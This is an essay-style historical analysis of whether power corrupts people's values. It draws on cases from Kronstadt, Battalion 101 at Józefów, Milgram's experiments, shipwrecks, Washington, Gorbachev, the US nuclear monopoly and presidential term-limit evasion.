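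The clearest test came at Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd whose sailors had been among the Bolsheviks' keenest supporters in 1917. In early March 1921 they rebelled, demanding new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. These demands were close to what the Bolsheviks had promised. Lenin admitted that the sailors did not want the Whites back, but he sent troops across the frozen sea to crush them, and courts sentenced more than 2,000 rebels to death. In the same month the party banned organized factions among its own members.

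At Kronstadt the Bolsheviks gave up rule by freely elected soviets, or at least postponed it indefinitely. They were still insecure, because peasants were in revolt and the economy had collapsed. But the White armies had left European Russia months before, and the rebels wanted the form of government that Lenin's book had called for.

Lenin probably wanted more than power, at least at first. Levitsky and Way point out that the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the major cities when they took over, yet they soon abolished private property and refused to pay Russia's foreign debts. A government that cared only about survival would have looked for allies. Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionaries take such risks because their ideology makes them confident of winning in the end. The same confidence can make people less worried about the harm they do along the way.

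### Oligarchy and privilege

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that any large organization ends up under the control of a few leaders, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy". He studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were officially committed to equality. A mass party needs full-time officials, who control the party's newspapers and money and gain experience that ordinary members lack. Most members are too busy to interfere, and many are grateful. The leaders' careers come to depend on the party, so they grow cautious and start to treat its survival as the goal.

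This mechanism doesn't require a war or even a government, and it describes the later Bolshevik party well. But it is not an iron law. Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues showed in *Union Democracy* (1956) that the American printers' union had for decades kept two competing internal parties that regularly replaced each other in office.

Oligarchy within a party doesn't have to lead to tyranny over a country either. The German Social Democrats took power in November 1918, held free elections within about ten weeks, and left the government in 1920 after losing votes. But they also used right-wing volunteer troops against a communist uprising in Berlin, and some of those troops murdered Rosa Luxemburg.

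Milovan Djilas fought beside the Yugoslav leader Tito and became one of the most powerful men in the country, but the party expelled him from its leadership in 1954 for demanding more democracy. In *The New Class* (1957), published in New York while he was in prison, he argued that communist officials had become a new ruling class. They decided who ran the factories and who got the profits, even though they did not own the factories on paper. They used this control to get villas, cars and good jobs, and they clung to power because their privileges depended on it.

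Djilas explains the later stages of communist rule better than the beginning, and his account doesn't fit Robespierre at all. Lenin lived modestly, and the Soviet party limited its members' pay until Stalin's government dropped the limit in the early 1930s. The Cheka had killed thousands before officials had many privileges to protect.

### War and siege

Defenders of revolutions usually blame war for the harshness of revolutionary governments. Seventeen of Levitsky and Way's twenty revolutions led to a civil or external war. The locations of executions in France support this explanation, and so does the growth of the Cheka after fighting spread in 1918.

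But the Bolsheviks had closed newspapers and dispersed the assembly before the full-scale civil war. Revolutionaries also provoke many of these wars. Levitsky and Way describe a sequence in which a new government seizes property, attacks religion or tries to export its revolution, and its victims and neighbours fight back. In their account, this threat then leads the government to build a powerful army and police and destroy rival organizations. In such cases, the threat results partly from the founding values.

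Danger doesn't explain the purges either. Cuba and Vietnam lived under threat from the United States for decades without large purges of their ruling parties. According to Levitsky and Way, scholars broadly agree that Stalin, Mao Zedong and Cambodia's Pol Pot used purges mainly to concentrate power. Years after Pol Pot's fall, his foreign minister, Ieng Sary, admitted that the regime had made up conspiracies to justify killing its own officials.

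War is also not necessary for a revolution to end in dictatorship. Revolutionaries in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau dropped or softened many of their measures to avoid a violent reaction. Their regimes were less durable than the others but still authoritarian. War seems to make revolutionary governments much harsher and stronger, but it doesn't seem to be the only reason they refuse to share power.

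### The American founders

Robespierre asked in 1794 what could control the people's representatives except their own virtue. James Madison had already given a different answer in *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. He wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Since they are not, he argued, a constitution should give each officeholder the means and the motive to resist the others.

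The constitution that the American founders drafted in 1787 divided power among Congress, the president and the courts, and made members of the House of Representatives face the voters every two years. The founders also had advantages that the French and the Russians lacked. The colonies had governed many of their own affairs through elected assemblies for generations, and after 1783 the enemy was across an ocean.

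The restraints soon proved necessary. In 1791 the states ratified an amendment that protected freedom of the press. Seven years later, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. President John Adams, a leading revolutionary, signed the law, and his officials used it to jail opposition editors. Some of the founders had broken one of their own principles, but voters were able to remove them. Adams lost the election of 1800 and gave up the presidency, and the law expired.

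The Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that all men are created equal, but the US Constitution, drafted in 1787, protected slavery. It counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slaveholding states more power. It also stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required the return of people who escaped. The first census, in 1790, recorded almost 700,000 enslaved people. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, called slavery a moral evil but enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed very few of them.

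Most of the slaveholders among the founders had owned people before the revolution, so power did not corrupt them in this respect. It did give the founders a chance to act on their words, but few took it. Several northern states began to abolish slavery, and Benjamin Franklin, who had once owned slaves, became president of an abolition society. But for most of the southern founders, "all men" had never included the people they owned. They kept nearly unlimited power over their slaves while carefully limiting the power that men like themselves could hold over one another.

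### Solidarity

Solidarity began in August 1980 as a strike at the Gdańsk shipyard in communist Poland and grew into a trade union with nearly ten million members. Its 1981 programme called for free speech, democratic local government and factories run by their workers. The government imposed martial law that December and banned the union, but it survived underground. In 1989, with the economy in crisis, the communists agreed to a partly free election. Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of 100 in the Senate. One of its advisers, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, became prime minister.

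The new government held to its political aims. It kept the press free, organized competitive elections and did not purge or imprison the communists as a group. Mazowiecki said he would draw a thick line between his government and the past. This restraint was also prudent, because communists still ran the army and the police when he took office.

Solidarity's economic promises fared much worse. Prices were rising by more than 50% a month in October 1989. In January 1990 the finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed most prices, cut subsidies and heavily taxed wage increases at state firms. Industrial output fell by about a quarter that year, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to around 16% by 1993. The union's leaders had largely dropped the idea of worker-run factories.

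Many workers saw this as a betrayal, and in the plain sense it was one, since a workers' movement had come to power and held down wages. But it is a poor example of power corrupting values, because several of Solidarity's advisers had come to favour markets during the 1980s, before they had any power, and the policy hurt their own supporters and cost them votes. In 1993 the successors of the old communist party won the parliamentary election, and Solidarity's politicians handed over the government. Lech Wałęsa, the electrician who had led the strike, became president in 1990 and often pushed the limits of his authority. He left office after narrowly losing the 1995 election to a former communist.

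Some of Solidarity's veterans did not remain good democrats. Jarosław Kaczyński, who took part in the 1989 negotiations, later founded the Law and Justice party. After it won a majority in 2015, it packed the constitutional court with its own judges and turned public television into a government mouthpiece. It lost its majority in 2023, and the opposition took office that December.

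## How do ordinary people act in conquests, wars and disasters?

Unlike revolutionary leaders, most people who end up in a conquest, a war or a shipwreck did not set out to win power, and some gain none. They may find themselves far from home, under orders to kill, or on a sinking ship, and the standards they learned in ordinary life may or may not hold there. Nobody counted how many people kept to their old standards during conquests, but there are figures for one German police battalion and a number of shipwrecks.

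### Hastings in Bengal

Warren Hastings governed Bengal from 1772 to 1785 for the East India Company, a British trading company that ruled much of eastern India. After he came home, the House of Commons impeached him, and the politician Edmund Burke led the prosecution before the House of Lords. Two of the main charges concerned money. Hastings had demanded extra payments from Chait Singh, the ruler of Benares, and arrested him when he was slow to pay. He had also pressed the ruler of Awadh to seize treasure from his mother and grandmother, and soldiers kept the women's servants in irons to get it.

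In a written defence in 1786, Hastings argued that Indian rulers had always exercised arbitrary power and that the Company had inherited it. Burke called this "geographical morality". In his opening speech of February 1788, printed in *Burke's Writings and Speeches, Volume the Ninth*, he mocked the idea that duties change with latitude, "as if, when you have crossed the equinoctial, all the virtues die". He also said Hastings was wrong about India, where Muslim and Hindu law bound rulers too, so a governor who ignored British standards could not claim to be following Indian ones.

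Hastings had better arguments than the one about arbitrary power, which his side later said a friend had drafted. The Company was short of money and fighting several wars at once, and he believed that Chait Singh and the two women were disloyal. In 1795, seven years after the trial opened, the Lords acquitted him on every charge.

Hastings is a poor example of a man who abandoned the morals he learned at home, because he first went to India as a clerk at seventeen and learned most of what he knew about government there. Burke's remarks about the East India Company's other employees are more useful. In a 1783 speech, he said that the boys Britain sent to India were no worse than those it kept at school or at a desk. He thought they went wrong because they got great power very young and took their fortunes home before anyone could make them answer for how they got them.

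### Las Casas changes his mind

Bartolomé de las Casas arrived on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in 1502, aged about eighteen. He became a colonist and held an *encomienda*, a grant of native people who had to work for him in return for protection and religious instruction. In 1511 a Dominican friar, Antonio de Montesinos, told the colonists of Santo Domingo that they were living in mortal sin and asked whether the Indians were not human beings. The colonists demanded a retraction, but he repeated the message the next Sunday.

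Las Casas was a priest by then, but he kept his workers. He later wrote that a friar refused him absolution for this. He then went to Cuba as a chaplain with the conquering army and saw Spanish soldiers massacre villagers who had brought them food. Even so, he accepted a new grant of workers. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he came across a biblical passage that likens taking a man's living to murdering him. He gave up his workers that summer and spent the next fifty years campaigning against the system.

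Few colonists followed his example. When the Spanish Crown passed laws in 1542 that would have phased out the grants, settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and the Crown soon withdrew the most important clause. The friars who had condemned the system from the start held no workers, so they had less to lose by opposing it.

Las Casas was also slow to extend his principles to Africans. In his early campaigns he proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the islands to spare the Indians, and only later wrote that enslaving Africans was just as wrong. Most of this account comes from the history he wrote decades later, and a convert may exaggerate how blind he once was. But he had little reason to invent the twelve years in which he profited from the system.

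### The Chatham Islands

The Moriori are descended from Polynesians who settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, by around 1500. After a period of bloody fighting, a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing and laid a curse on anyone who disobeyed. From then on, men settled quarrels with a duel that ended when someone drew blood. The Moriori kept this rule for about three centuries.

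In November and December 1835, about 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes arrived with muskets on a ship they had commandeered. They shared ancestors with the Moriori, but they came from a society at war, and stronger tribes had driven them from their land. The Moriori fed and nursed the first arrivals, many of whom were ill after the voyage.

When the newcomers began to claim the land, the Moriori men held a council. They outnumbered the invaders, and some of the younger men wanted to fight. The elders replied that Nunuku's law bound them whatever the danger, and the council decided to offer to share the islands. The invaders attacked before the Moriori could make the offer. They killed about 300 people, out of perhaps 1,700, and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about a hundred were left.

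The Moriori kept the rule against killing under conditions that Nunuku could hardly have foreseen, and it left them defenceless. The invaders don't seem to have broken any rule of their own. One of them later told a court that they had acted according to their customs, which allowed a tribe to take land by conquest. A few years afterwards the two invading tribes fought each other over territory on the islands, but they seem to have held back because many of them had relatives on the other side.

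### One day in Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of nearly 500 Germans, and historians know unusually well how many of its men refused to kill. In *One Day in Jozefow* (1991), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the battalion's actions from interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. The men had not been selected as likely killers. Most were working-class men from Hamburg, such as dockers and truck drivers, and their average age was 39. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all had grown up before the Nazis came to power.

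At dawn on 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp gathered the men of his unit, the German Reserve Police Battalion 101, at the Polish village of Józefów. Close to tears, he told them that they had orders to round up the village's 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men stepped forward. By dusk the others had shot about 1,500 people, most of them women, children and the elderly.

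The dozen men who openly opted out were less than 3% of the battalion, but others avoided the shooting less openly. One lieutenant learned of the plan the day before and obtained a different assignment. During the day, some men asked their sergeants for guard duty or loitered by the trucks, and others shot a few people and then could not go on. In *Ordinary Men*, his 1992 book about the battalion, Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men did not become killers.

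Fear of punishment does not explain why so few refused. Browning points out that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case of anyone being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The lieutenant went on refusing, returned to Hamburg that November and received a promotion. Even he once led his men to a massacre, when the local Security Police gave the order and Trapp was not there to protect him.

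Browning thinks conformity mattered most. A man who refused left the horrible work to his comrades and implied that they were doing wrong. Most of those who refused softened the criticism by saying they were too weak to kill, so they never challenged the idea that killing took strength. Career also mattered. Two of the men who refused said they had trades or businesses at home and did not need to advance in the police.

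The men soon got used to killing. Browning reports that almost all of them were horrified at first, but they found the later actions much easier, and some began to volunteer. By then the battalion was mostly forcing Jews onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, where others killed them. Decades later the men could still describe Józefów with horror, but they talked about the trains as if they had hardly been involved.

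### Did the killers think it was wrong?

Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, studied many of the same interrogations and concluded that the men had wanted to kill. He and Browning argued their cases at a symposium, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum published as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). Goldhagen argued that long before Hitler, most Germans had come to see Jews as powerful and evil, and that the killers thought the extermination was just. If he is right, the men's values on this point were already terrible, so Józefów is not a case of good values failing under pressure.

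Goldhagen's best evidence is cruelty that nobody had ordered. Policemen requested copies of photographs of the killings as souvenirs. One member of the battalion said that so many men volunteered for firing squads, even at Józefów, that some had to stay behind. During a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants told the guards to stop killing and treat the prisoners well. The guards then killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women.

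Browning agreed that many Germans killed voluntarily, but he did not think hatred of Jews was enough to explain it. He cited Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. Rufeisen, who had no reason to make the policemen look better than they were, recalled that three of the thirteen never took part in killing Jews and that the men seemed to regard these operations as dirty. Browning also described some policemen who heard on their way to the cinema that a Pole had shot a colleague. They went to the village of Niezdów, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, burned the village down and then went to the cinema.

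Browning's other comparison is weaker. Battalion 101 included fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. One German witness said they were present at every action, but no one else described their role in detail. Two of them later wrote about their service, listing every small act of resistance but never mentioning Jews, and Browning infers partly from this omission that the Luxembourgers killed Jews.

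The deaths on the Helmbrechts march are hard to explain without hatred of the victims, and Browning doesn't deny that antisemitism mattered. But if the men at Józefów thought the killing was just, it is odd that so many of them were bitter about it and avoided the subject afterwards. Goldhagen attributes these reactions to disgust at the blood. The interrogations can't settle this, because the men were talking to prosecutors and had strong reason to hide what they had felt about Jews.

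### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary Americans would hurt a stranger because a scientist told them to. Each participant thought he was helping with research on memory. He read out pairs of words to a "learner" and had to give him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. As the voltage rose, the actor complained, cried out, demanded to leave and finally fell silent. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice."

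Milgram varied the arrangement, usually with 40 people in each version:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch and the participant only assists | 93% |
| The learner is in the next room and his protests are audible | 63% |
| The learner is in the same room | 40% |
| The participant has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| The experimenter gives his instructions by telephone | about 20% |
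| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |

Very few of Milgram's participants seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. When he let them choose the voltage, nearly all gave shocks near the lowest level. Browning notes that many participants secretly gave weaker shocks when the experimenter was not watching, much as some policemen spared Jews when no zealous comrade was there to report it.

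Ethics rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's obedience experiment. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to leave, and found 70% of participants ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people reached the same point. Neither study shows how many would have gone to 450 volts, though about four in five of Milgram's participants who passed 150 did.

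Milgram's original figures may overstate how many people would do real harm. Gina Perry, who studied his archive, found that the experimenter often pressed people well beyond the four scripted prompts and that many participants suspected a trick. In a later analysis, she and her colleagues found that participants who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse.

Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible for what they do and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who ran the BBC prison study, think Milgram's participants continued because they believed in the research and wanted to help the scientist. They point out that in Burger's study nobody continued after the fourth prompt, the only one that was clearly an order. However, only people who had already resisted three prompts heard it. So Haslam,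 Reicher and a colleague ran an online experiment in which each person heard only one kind of prompt. People went further when the prompt appealed to the needs of the research than when it was an order. But their task was to choose insulting words for groups of people in photographs, which is much milder than believing you are giving a man electric shocks.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, a decent person can do serious harm without giving up his values when someone persuades him that the harm serves a worthwhile purpose. Trapp tried similar persuasion at Józefów when he told his men to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany.

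### Fires, floods and sinking ships

In most disasters nobody orders anyone to do harm, and people usually behave well. Sociologists have interviewed survivors of tornadoes, fires and floods since the 1950s and found that mass panic is rare and that neighbours do much of the early rescue work. The 2019 review *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* attributes this partly to existing relationships and everyday norms that stay in force. When a crowd crushed people at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men. In a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, the old and infirm got more help than the able-bodied.

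Fear that social order will break down can do more damage than the disorder itself. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the media reported a wave of murders among people sheltering in the Superdome stadium, but the reports were almost entirely false. Meanwhile, police officers shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

Shipwrecks are a harder test, because a place in a lifeboat for one person may mean none for another. When the Titanic sank in 1912, 70% of the women and children survived, according to ASIS International's *Every Man For Himself* (2012). Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler (2010) compared the Titanic with the Lusitania, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915. About a third of the people on each ship survived. Women and children had much better chances than men on the Titanic, but not on the Lusitania, where young adults were most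 likely to survive.

The Titanic took two hours and forty minutes to sink, and the Lusitania only eighteen minutes. Frey and his colleagues suggest that people in immediate danger act on instinct, but return to social norms if they have time. But the ships differed in other ways. The Lusitania tilted so sharply that the crew could not use many of the lifeboats properly, and scrambling for a boat or surviving in the water takes strength.

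The Titanic looks like an exception in a larger sample. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. Elinder and Erixson sum up human behaviour in such situations as "every man for himself". Only 17.8% of the women survived, compared with 34.5% of the men, and crew members survived more often than passengers.

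Survival rates alone can't establish that conclusion. A man may survive a shipwreck that kills a woman because he pushed past her, or because he swims better and isn't wearing a long skirt. Women's disadvantage has shrunk since the First World War, which could be because men behave better, but also because women wear lighter clothes and more of them learn to swim. Crew members may survive more often because they know the ship and are often awake and on deck when it gets into trouble. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* explains that even for the Titanic, it is surprisingly difficult to measure how far people followed the rule of women and children first, partly because there were so many more men on board.

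The shipwreck figures and the disaster interviews conflict less than they seem to. Interviews can show who helped whom, but only survivors can be interviewed, and they may prefer to remember kindness. Survival rates avoid that bias because they include the dead, though they don't show how anyone behaved. Together, the two sources suggest that people usually help each other when helping requires little sacrifice or when both can get out alive, and that far fewer will give up their own place.

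### When norms hold

Authority can support a norm as well as break one. *Every Man for Himself! Gender, Norms and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (2012), a working paper by Elinder and Erixson, finds that captains can enforce decent conduct in an evacuation. The Moriori elders also prevailed over men who wanted to fight. Trapp's authority had a weaker effect. He let his men refuse, but he did not refuse himself, and the orders from above still stood.

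It is less clear that people behave better when they have time to think. The lieutenant who heard about the Józefów massacre a day early asked for another assignment, while the other men had only moments to decide in front of their comrades. But the shooting lasted all day, and most of them kept going. Las Casas took twelve years to change his mind. Elinder and Erixson found no link between how long a ship took to sink and how far people followed social norms. With only 18 ships, they could easily have missed one, but their result counts against Frey and his colleagues' explanation that people followed norms more on the Titanic than on the Lusitania because the Titanic sank more slowly.

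Distance from home probably helped weaken restraint in Bengal and Poland, where there were few people whose disapproval would have mattered. But distance was not essential, since Milgram's participants were close to home, and some of the policemen later sent to Poland had guarded the building in Hamburg, their home city, where the authorities assembled Jews for deportation.

Whether people see a victim as one of their own seems to matter more. Browning writes that war and racism put Jews outside the "community of human obligation". Robespierre similarly excluded his opponents when he declared that only republicans were citizens. A killer's view of a victim can change even during a massacre. After shooting one person at Józefów, a policeman learned that his next victim was a mother from the German city of Kassel, who was there with her daughter, and he asked to stop.

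## When have people with great power held back or given it up?

Most of the policemen who refused to shoot at Józefów had never wanted the power they gave up. Rulers have usually worked hard to get power, so when one of them gives it up, that is stronger evidence that values can survive it.

A case of someone giving up power, or declining to use it, counts against the idea that power corrupts only if the person could have kept or used it, knew this, and acted for some reason other than fear, illness or a better offer. The reason is the hardest part to judge, because people who retire tend to describe their motives in flattering terms and most have more than one.

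### Eight famous cases

| Case | Could he have kept or used it? | Did he know? | Other reasons than fear, illness or a better offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnatus, 458 BC | Perhaps | Unknown | Unknown, since much of the story is legend |
| Sulla, by 79 BC | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Diocletian, 305 | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, after a grave illness |
| Charles V, 1555–56 | For a while | Yes | Few, given his gout and his defeats |
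| Washington, 1783 | Doubtful by December | Partly | Yes |
| Washington, 1797 | Yes | Yes | Some, though he was tired of the job |
| Mandela, 1999 | Yes, for one more term | Yes | Yes, though he was 80 |
| Gorbachev, 1989 | Yes, at least for a time | Yes | Some, though force would have cost a lot |

Cincinnatus is the model for later stories of leaders giving up power. In the historian Livy's version, the Romans call him from his farm to be dictator, an emergency office with almost unlimited authority for up to six months. He rescues a trapped army and resigns on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, without reliable records of the period. Even in his account, Cincinnatus stays in office until a court has convicted the man whose false evidence drove his son into exile.

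Sulla is a surprising example of a ruler who gave up power. He took Rome by force, became dictator with no time limit, and published lists of enemies to be killed, a method that Augustus later copied. Then he resigned and retired to the country, though nobody could have forced him out. But by then he had killed most of the people he had reason to fear and rewritten the constitution to his liking. His case shows that a person can abuse power severely and still give it up willingly.

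Diocletian abdicated as Roman emperor after months of serious illness. Lactantius, a hostile Christian writer, claimed that a junior colleague had bullied him into it, but Diocletian later turned down a request to return to power. Charles V, who ruled Spain, the Netherlands and the Holy Roman Empire, had such bad gout when he abdicated that he leaned on another man's shoulder at the ceremony. He had also failed to suppress Protestantism in Germany. He passed his lands to his son and his brother.

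Nelson Mandela is a much better case. He stepped down after one five-year term, although South Africa's constitution allowed him a second and his party won about two thirds of the vote without him. His deputy, Thabo Mbeki, was already running much of the government, so Mandela gave up less daily control than his title suggests. His age probably mattered too, but age doesn't make every president leave. Robert Mugabe stayed in power in neighboring Zimbabwe until soldiers removed him at 93.

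### Washington

George Washington gave up power twice. He resigned as commander of the American army in December 1783, at the end of the war against Britain, and he left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, though no law required him to.

During the Revolutionary War, Congress often failed to pay the army. In 1782 Lewis Nicola, one of Washington's colonels, suggested that Washington become king. Washington replied that nothing in the war had pained him more. In March 1783, at the army's camp at Newburgh, New York, an anonymous letter urged the officers to refuse to disband unless Congress met their demands. Washington called them together and talked them out of it. Nine months later he handed his commission back to Congress and went home to Virginia.

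A sceptic can reply that by then Washington had little to seize. Most of the soldiers had gone home in the summer, and only several hundred remained in service. The country consisted of thirteen states with their own legislatures and militias, and Congress could not levy taxes. Washington also gained from giving up his command. Educated Americans knew the story of Cincinnatus, and following his example was a sure way to lasting fame. In 1789 the electors unanimously chose Washington as president, partly because he had shown that he would give power back.

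The first half of this argument applies to Washington's resignation in December 1783, but not to the Newburgh meeting that March. At the time of the meeting, the army still existed, was angry, and trusted him. He could have used it to threaten Congress without conquering thirteen states. The meeting is therefore better evidence of his restraint than the resignation.

The point about fame is harder to answer. Washington cared intensely about his reputation, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that powerful people may behave better when others are watching. Still, wanting to be famous for giving up power is a value that most ambitious generals lack, and Washington kept it through eight years of command.

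George Washington would almost certainly have won a third term as president in 1796. But he was 64 and weary of attacks in the newspapers. He had wanted to leave four years earlier, when he asked James Madison to draft a farewell address. Giving up a job is less of a sacrifice for someone who dislikes it, but his departure set a custom that lasted until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940.

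The most awkward evidence for Washington's admirers is his treatment of the people he enslaved, over whom nobody challenged his power. In May 1796, a few months before he published his farewell address, Ona Judge, a young woman enslaved by his household, escaped from the president's house in Philadelphia. He asked federal officials to get her back, and he was still trying in 1799. In his will he freed the more than 120 people he owned himself, but only after his wife's death.

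### Gorbachev

When Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, his country had more than half a million troops in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system. In 1989 communists lost control of Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

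Gorbachev had the means to stop this, at least for a time. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed in East Germany alone. In June 1989 the Chinese government had shown in Beijing that a communist party could still survive a crisis by shooting protesters, so he can't have thought that force was bound to fail.

On the sceptical reading, Gorbachev never meant to give anything up. BloombergQuint's *History Is Filled With Self Destructing Dictators* says the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, picked the wrong man to preserve its power. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, places Gorbachev among rulers who slid down a "slippery slope", making concessions they expected to strengthen the regime. Gorbachev's memoirs show that he wanted a revived Communist Party to govern within unchanged borders. When someone asked him whether he was moving left or right, he said he was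 "going around in circles".

The sceptic also argues that by the time Gorbachev could see where his reforms were leading, force had become too expensive. The Soviet economy was failing, he needed Western loans, and his army had just left Afghanistan after nine years of war. Minutes from 1981 suggest that even the much more hardline Politburo of the time had decided against invading Poland.

Under Gorbachev, the army did use force inside the Soviet Union. Soviet troops killed about 20 people at a demonstration in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than 100 in Baku in January 1990, and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. Gorbachev had approved a state of emergency in Baku. He denied ordering the killings in Tbilisi and Vilnius, and historians disagree about how much he knew.

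Miscalculation may explain how Gorbachev got into this position, but not what he did next. When the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, nobody could still believe that his reforms were strengthening the Soviet bloc, yet he did not send in the troops. The likely consequences of using force made restraint sensible, but rulers have often accepted ruinous consequences to keep an empire. Some of his own colleagues tried to overthrow him in August 1991 to save the Soviet Union, so a different leader might well have used force in 1989. Gorbachev's dislike of bloodshed therefore probably mattered, though the killings in Baku suggest that this dislike had limits once the country itself was at risk. His resignation in December 1991 doesn't meet any part of the test, because the country he presided over had already broken up.

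### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It had shown it was willing to use them by destroying two Japanese cities. A state's restraint is harder to interpret than a person's, because it may come from disagreement among officials rather than from anyone's conscience.

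Several prominent people thought the country should exploit its advantage while it lasted:

- General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that a realistic United States would let no country make atomic weapons unless it was a firm and trusted ally, and would destroy any such effort early.
- Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.
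- The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued more than once between 1945 and 1948 that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

Russell expected the Soviets to give way, but he accepted that the threat had to be real. He thought a war soon, while only one side had nuclear weapons, would be far less terrible than a later war between two nuclear powers. For some years he denied having said this, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

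The small size of the arsenal explains much of why nothing came of these ideas in the first three years. According to figures the government later released, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. It stored them unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not drop atomic bombs.

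By 1949 the arsenal was much larger, but American officers still doubted that it could win a war. A committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not force a surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence thought the Soviets would probably not have a bomb until 1953, so Truman did not know how soon they would have one.

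The small size of the American arsenal can't fully explain why the United States held back, because it was partly a choice. The United States sent most of its army home and was slow to build more bombs, though some of the delay came from technical trouble with its reactors. A government determined to exploit its monopoly would have built them faster. In 1946 the United States also proposed putting atomic energy under the control of an international agency. The Soviets rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its own bombs until the controls were working.

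Truman's reluctance seems real. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic attacks because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. In 1948 he refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs, which he said killed women and children and were not ordinary weapons. He had already used two by then, so his words show second thoughts more than consistent principle. The atomic monopoly is a fair example of leaders declining to threaten and bully, but a weak example of leaders declining to win a war they could have won, because their experts told them they couldn't win it.

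### How often presidents leave on time

Term limits can help show how common restraint is, which famous cases can't, because they set a date on which a president has to leave or find a way around the rule. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) looked at every presidential term limit that fell due between 2000 and August 2018, except in a few small or unusual countries. They found 234 such dates in 106 countries and 60 attempts to get around the limit, of which about 40 succeeded.

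Versteeg and colleagues say about one third of presidents tried to stay past their term limits, though 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. Outside the strongest democracies, they put the share at about half. None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Forty tried to amend it. Others adopted a new constitution and restarted the count of terms, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections, or installed a successor they hoped to control. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election.

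Presidents made no serious attempt to evade roughly three quarters of these term limits. But the difference between strong and weak democracies suggests that much of this restraint depends on what presidents think they can get away with. When attempts failed, the president's conscience was rarely the reason. Most met widespread popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the parliament. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped one.

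The three quarters also include presidents who would have stayed if they could. Versteeg and colleagues counted an attempt to stay only if someone took formal action, or if the president took concrete steps and the plan caused serious unrest. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew it would fail. He is counted as leaving on time, although he fails the first part of the test.

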